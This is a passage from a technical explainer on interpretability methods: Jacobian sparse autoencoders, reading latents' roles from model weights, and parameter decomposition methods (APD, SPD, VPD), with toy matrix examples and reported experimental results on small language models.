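With 32,000 latents in each SAE, a full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. Farnik and colleagues compute only the entries for active latents, since the rest are zero. With $k = 32$ active latents in each SAE, there are at most 1,024 such entries, and a formula derived by hand gives them without repeated passes through the layer. Training a pair of SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

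If $\lambda$ is too small, the connections remain dense, and if it is too large, the reconstructions get worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. For Pythia-410M, a value of about 0.5 made the Jacobian far sparser while preserving the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary SAEs did. Descriptions of the latents also scored about as well as those for ordinary SAEs.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on a Pythia model with random weights, measuring what share of the possible connections exceeded various thresholds. The trained model had substantially fewer strong connections than the random one, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and adding the Jacobian penalty reduced them by much more in the trained model. Interpretability scores had barely separated trained from random networks, so the sparsity of the connections is better evidence of learned structure. But this sparsity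 depends on both dictionaries together, and the example of a layer that doubles both variables shows that a wrong pair can also have sparse connections.

A Jacobian describes only small changes, but the layer was nearly linear when expressed in these latents. The researchers subtracted 1 from an input latent, whose median value was 2.5, and the Jacobian accurately predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of pairs. Many of those pairs presumably had connections close to zero, for which the correct prediction is almost no change. This helps with tracing a computation, because latents that are unconnected under small changes usually stay unconnected under larger ones. The method has so far covered only one feedforward layer at a time, so it cannot trace a feature through the attention layers or across a whole model.

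### Reading a latent's role from the weights

It is also possible to keep an ordinary SAE and use the model's weights to work out what each latent does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the latents of public SAEs with four sets of weights. Let $\mathbf{e}_i$ be the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction. Leaving out the model's normalization steps, the comparisons are:

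| Product | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{e}_i$ with the token embeddings | which input tokens switch the latent on |
| $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the unembedding matrix | which next tokens the latent promotes |
| $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the next layer's query weights | how the latent changes what its token attends to |
| $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the next layer's key weights | how the latent changes the attention its token receives |

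None of these calculations requires running the model on text. Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores were concentrated on few tokens. One latent in Gemma-2-9B promoted "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". On average, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met all three conditions for the tokens they promote. These shares depend on cutoffs that they set at the median of one layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early latents promoted a coherent set of tokens, while more than half did in the last layer. The pattern was reversed for the tokens that switch latents on.

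To check these readings, they set latents to zero on the text that activated them most and measured how much this changed the score of the token each latent promoted most. They compared each semantic latent with a non-semantic one of matching decoder length that fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

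Some of this agreement follows from how the researchers selected the latents. Ablation subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$, and they chose latents for which the product of $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the unembedding matrix was large for a few tokens, so the direct effect on those tokens is large by construction. The experiment also shows that the layers in between do not cancel this effect. The same caution applies to the attention results. Ablating latents identified from the weights as specialized queries changed the target attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating matched latents. For specialized keys, the change was 9 to 37 times as large.

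This approach partly meets Heimersheim's demand that researchers recognize model features from the weights. It can show, for example, that a latent mainly directs attention and has no clear meaning as a set of words. But the directions still come from an SAE trained on activations, and a mixture of two model features can also promote a coherent set of tokens. Researchers can therefore use the weights to learn what a direction would do, but this doesn't show that the model uses it as a separate variable.

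### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Goodfire objects to dictionary methods in general because they treat the parameters of each layer as a black box. *Parameter decomposition* starts with those parameters. It writes all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and splits this vector into components of the same length:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Countless sums satisfy this equation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, added two requirements: each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, acting on few directions in few layers. If a decomposition satisfies the equation and both requirements, they consider its components to be the network's mechanisms.

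The network that stores five features as a pentagon is an example. Its weight matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns, and column $i$ is the direction $\mathbf{W}_i$ of feature $i$. The desired decomposition has five components, each of which keeps one column of $W$ and sets the other four to zero.

The other requirements rule out two answers that look simpler. The whole matrix could be a single component, which would add up correctly and use only one component per input, but that component would not be simple. Each of the ten entries could also be its own component, but most features would then need two components rather than one.

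*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, searches for the components by repeating these steps:

1. Add up all the components and penalize the squared difference between the sum and the original weights.
2. For each input, estimate the importance of every component by multiplying it by the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, this attribution is 2 for component 1 and 0 for the others. It is 2 instead of 1 because the network uses the same weights to store the feature and to read it.
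3. Add up only the $k$ components with the largest attributions, run the network with these weights, and penalize any difference from the original output. With component 1 alone, the pentagon network outputs 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest, exactly as it does with all its weights.
4. Penalize active components that act along many directions. The penalty is the sum of the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along its main directions, each raised to a power below 1.

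The components should describe the network as well as its input. If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their directions add up to a vector that points along feature 2. The network then wrongly outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and 0 for everything else. A faithful decomposition must reproduce this mistake, and it needs components 1, 2 and 3 to do so, even though only two features are active. A limit of $k=2$ components would be too strict here, so researchers cannot always set $k$ by counting the active features in the input.

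APD recovered the known components of a toy model of superposition with small errors. It also largely separated the functions in networks that compute more nonlinear functions than they have neurons, including one that spreads each function over several layers. Apollo Research acknowledged that these results required a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed mechanisms, probably because of the fixed $k$. APD also needs a lot of memory, because each component takes up as much as the original network.

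### Random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed both the form of the components and the test of whether an input needs them. The new method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of the form

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\,\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes one direction, $\mathbf{u}_c$. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, describing a subcomponent by these two vectors takes 3,840 numbers, instead of the roughly 2.4 million in a full matrix. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can still separate features in superposition. In the pentagon network, $\mathbf{v}_1$ would pick out input 1 and $\mathbf{u}_1$ would be $\mathbf{W}_1$.

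SPD also trains a small network to predict the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each subcomponent on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

Training penalizes differences between the masked network's output and the original network's output. A second penalty pushes the importances toward zero, and a third makes the unmasked subcomponents add up to the original weights. To reduce noise, training also applies the output penalty with one layer masked at a time.

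Suppose again that only feature 1 is active in the pentagon network. If subcomponent 1 has importance 1 and the others have importance 0, output 1 stays at 0.69. Each neighbouring output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.31m_c - 0.31)$, which is 0 whatever the mask. The other two outputs also stay at 0, so every combination of masks gives the right answer. If subcomponent 1 had importance 0 instead, halving the subcomponent would reduce output 1 to 0, and the resulting output penalty would show that the importance was wrong.

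Testing many combinations matters because removing all supposedly unimportant parts together can hide errors. Consider a layer that copies two numbers, so its weight matrix is the identity, and suppose its inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One could split the matrix into

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad -A$$

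These parts add up to the identity, and each input needs only one of $B$, $C$ and $A$. $A$ is a false component for one particular input, like the transcoder's latent for a repeated point. Keeping only the part each input needs gives perfect outputs. But if $B$ stays on while $A$ is used for (1, 1), the output is (2, 1). Random masks reveal this error, and the decomposition into $B$ and $C$ alone avoids it.

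Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models used to test APD. SPD also succeeded on two harder models that APD could not practically decompose, and it was less sensitive to its settings than APD.

### A small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its version, VPD, adds adversarial masks to the random ones, using gradients to search for the combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage.

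It also adds a penalty on how often the model needs a subcomponent. Two unrelated mechanisms can share one subcomponent if they never operate together, for instance if one responds to positive values along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and the other to negative values. For a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens and unimportant on the rest, the new penalty is proportional to

$$n\log_2(1+n)$$

Two subcomponents that are each needed on 500 tokens therefore incur a total penalty about 10% lower than one needed on 1,000 tokens, which pushes training toward separating the mechanisms.

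VPD split the model's 24 attention and feedforward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 had non-zero importance at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different masks. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
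|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The important subcomponents thus reproduce much of the model's behavior but lose most of what it learned later in training. When each method used its usual training objective, VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same prediction loss. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives, though VPD's performance degraded less than the transcoders' when the test differed from the training objective.

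The number of subcomponents in use depended much less on dictionary size than the number of active transcoder latents, which rose almost in proportion to it. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use, counted in a somewhat different way. SAEs trained on a circle keep dividing it as their dictionaries grow, so the stable count is good evidence that the random and adversarial masks prevent one form of arbitrary splitting.

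VPD also separates two quantities that methods based on density tend to equate. A subcomponent's *activation* measures how strongly the current activation vector points along the direction it reads:

$$a_c = \|\mathbf{u}_c\|\,(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

A subcomponent's causal importance measures whether the model's output depends on it. A subcomponent can have a large activation but no importance, because later parts of the model may suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that, in superposition, there will be many more interactions like this than important ones.

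A subcomponent that fires often can still be meaningful. In one attention layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Together they direct attention to recent tokens, and their weights span several attention heads, the units into which the layer is divided. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most others changed it very little.

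In a prompt that required a closing angle bracket, removing two feedforward subcomponents lowered the bracket's predicted probability from 0.547 to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions toward other closing symbols. The researchers also rewrote the output direction of one subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons, which made the model complete them as surprised faces. A small set of extra weights trained on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects than this edit. The researchers had also chosen a behavior that was unusually easy to edit. A follow-up, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, destroyed the same model's ability to predict German text by adjusting one number that multiplies one component.

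As with steering, these effects do not prove that the directions are exactly right. Requiring that the remaining subcomponents be removable in any combination gives stronger evidence. According to the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adversarial ablation was important for identifying which subcomponents an output depends on. The researchers think this casts doubt on methods that find small subnetworks without such a test.

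### What the decomposition still assumes

The adversarial test also shows that VPD falls far short of its own requirement. After the search for damaging masks had run for 20 steps, the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore change the output drastically.

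Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can combine faint interference from many unused circuits until it changes the output. A decomposition robust to every such combination might have to count those circuits as important and become much longer. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest judging it by the ablations researchers would realistically perform.

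The method also assumes a particular kind of simplicity by restricting each subcomponent to one reading direction and one writing direction. A single subcomponent can't represent a mechanism that needs several, so researchers have to group subcomponents afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a grouping method but did not carefully tune the setting that controls group size. They describe the frequency penalty as only a proxy for computational simplicity, for which no general measure exists. Researchers must also choose the relative weights of the five terms in the training loss and the exponent in the importance penalty.

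The newer versions need much less compute than APD, but compute is still a limit. A model with 67 million parameters is very small by current standards, and training requires running the masked model repeatedly and searching for damaging masks. The network that predicts importance is itself a transformer that reads the original model's activations across all layers.

Finally, the choice of components still depends on the data. The layer that copies two numbers can be split into $B$ and $C$, as before, or into

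$$A = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad A' = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both pairs add up to the identity. On the input (1, 1), the first pair needs both parts, while the second needs only $A$, because $A'$ has no effect whatever its mask. On (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first pair needs one part and the second needs two. If a share $q$ of the inputs is (1, 1), the average number of necessary parts is

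$$1 + q \;\text{ for } B \text{ and } C, \qquad 2 - q \;\text{ for } A \text{ and } A'$$

If more than half of the inputs are exact copies of (1, 1), counting necessary parts favors the diagonal $A$. If the two numbers vary independently, $A'$ is needed on almost every input and the advantage disappears. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the concentration of the data differs.

Even when the data favors the diagonal, parameter decomposition keeps both parts, and their sum still gives the right output for any new input. An SAE trained only on (1, 1) could discard the other direction. In parameter decomposition, the error would be in the importances instead. If the predictor had been trained only on copies of (1, 1), it might mark $A'$ as removable on (1, 0), even though removing it changes the output to (0.5, 0.5).
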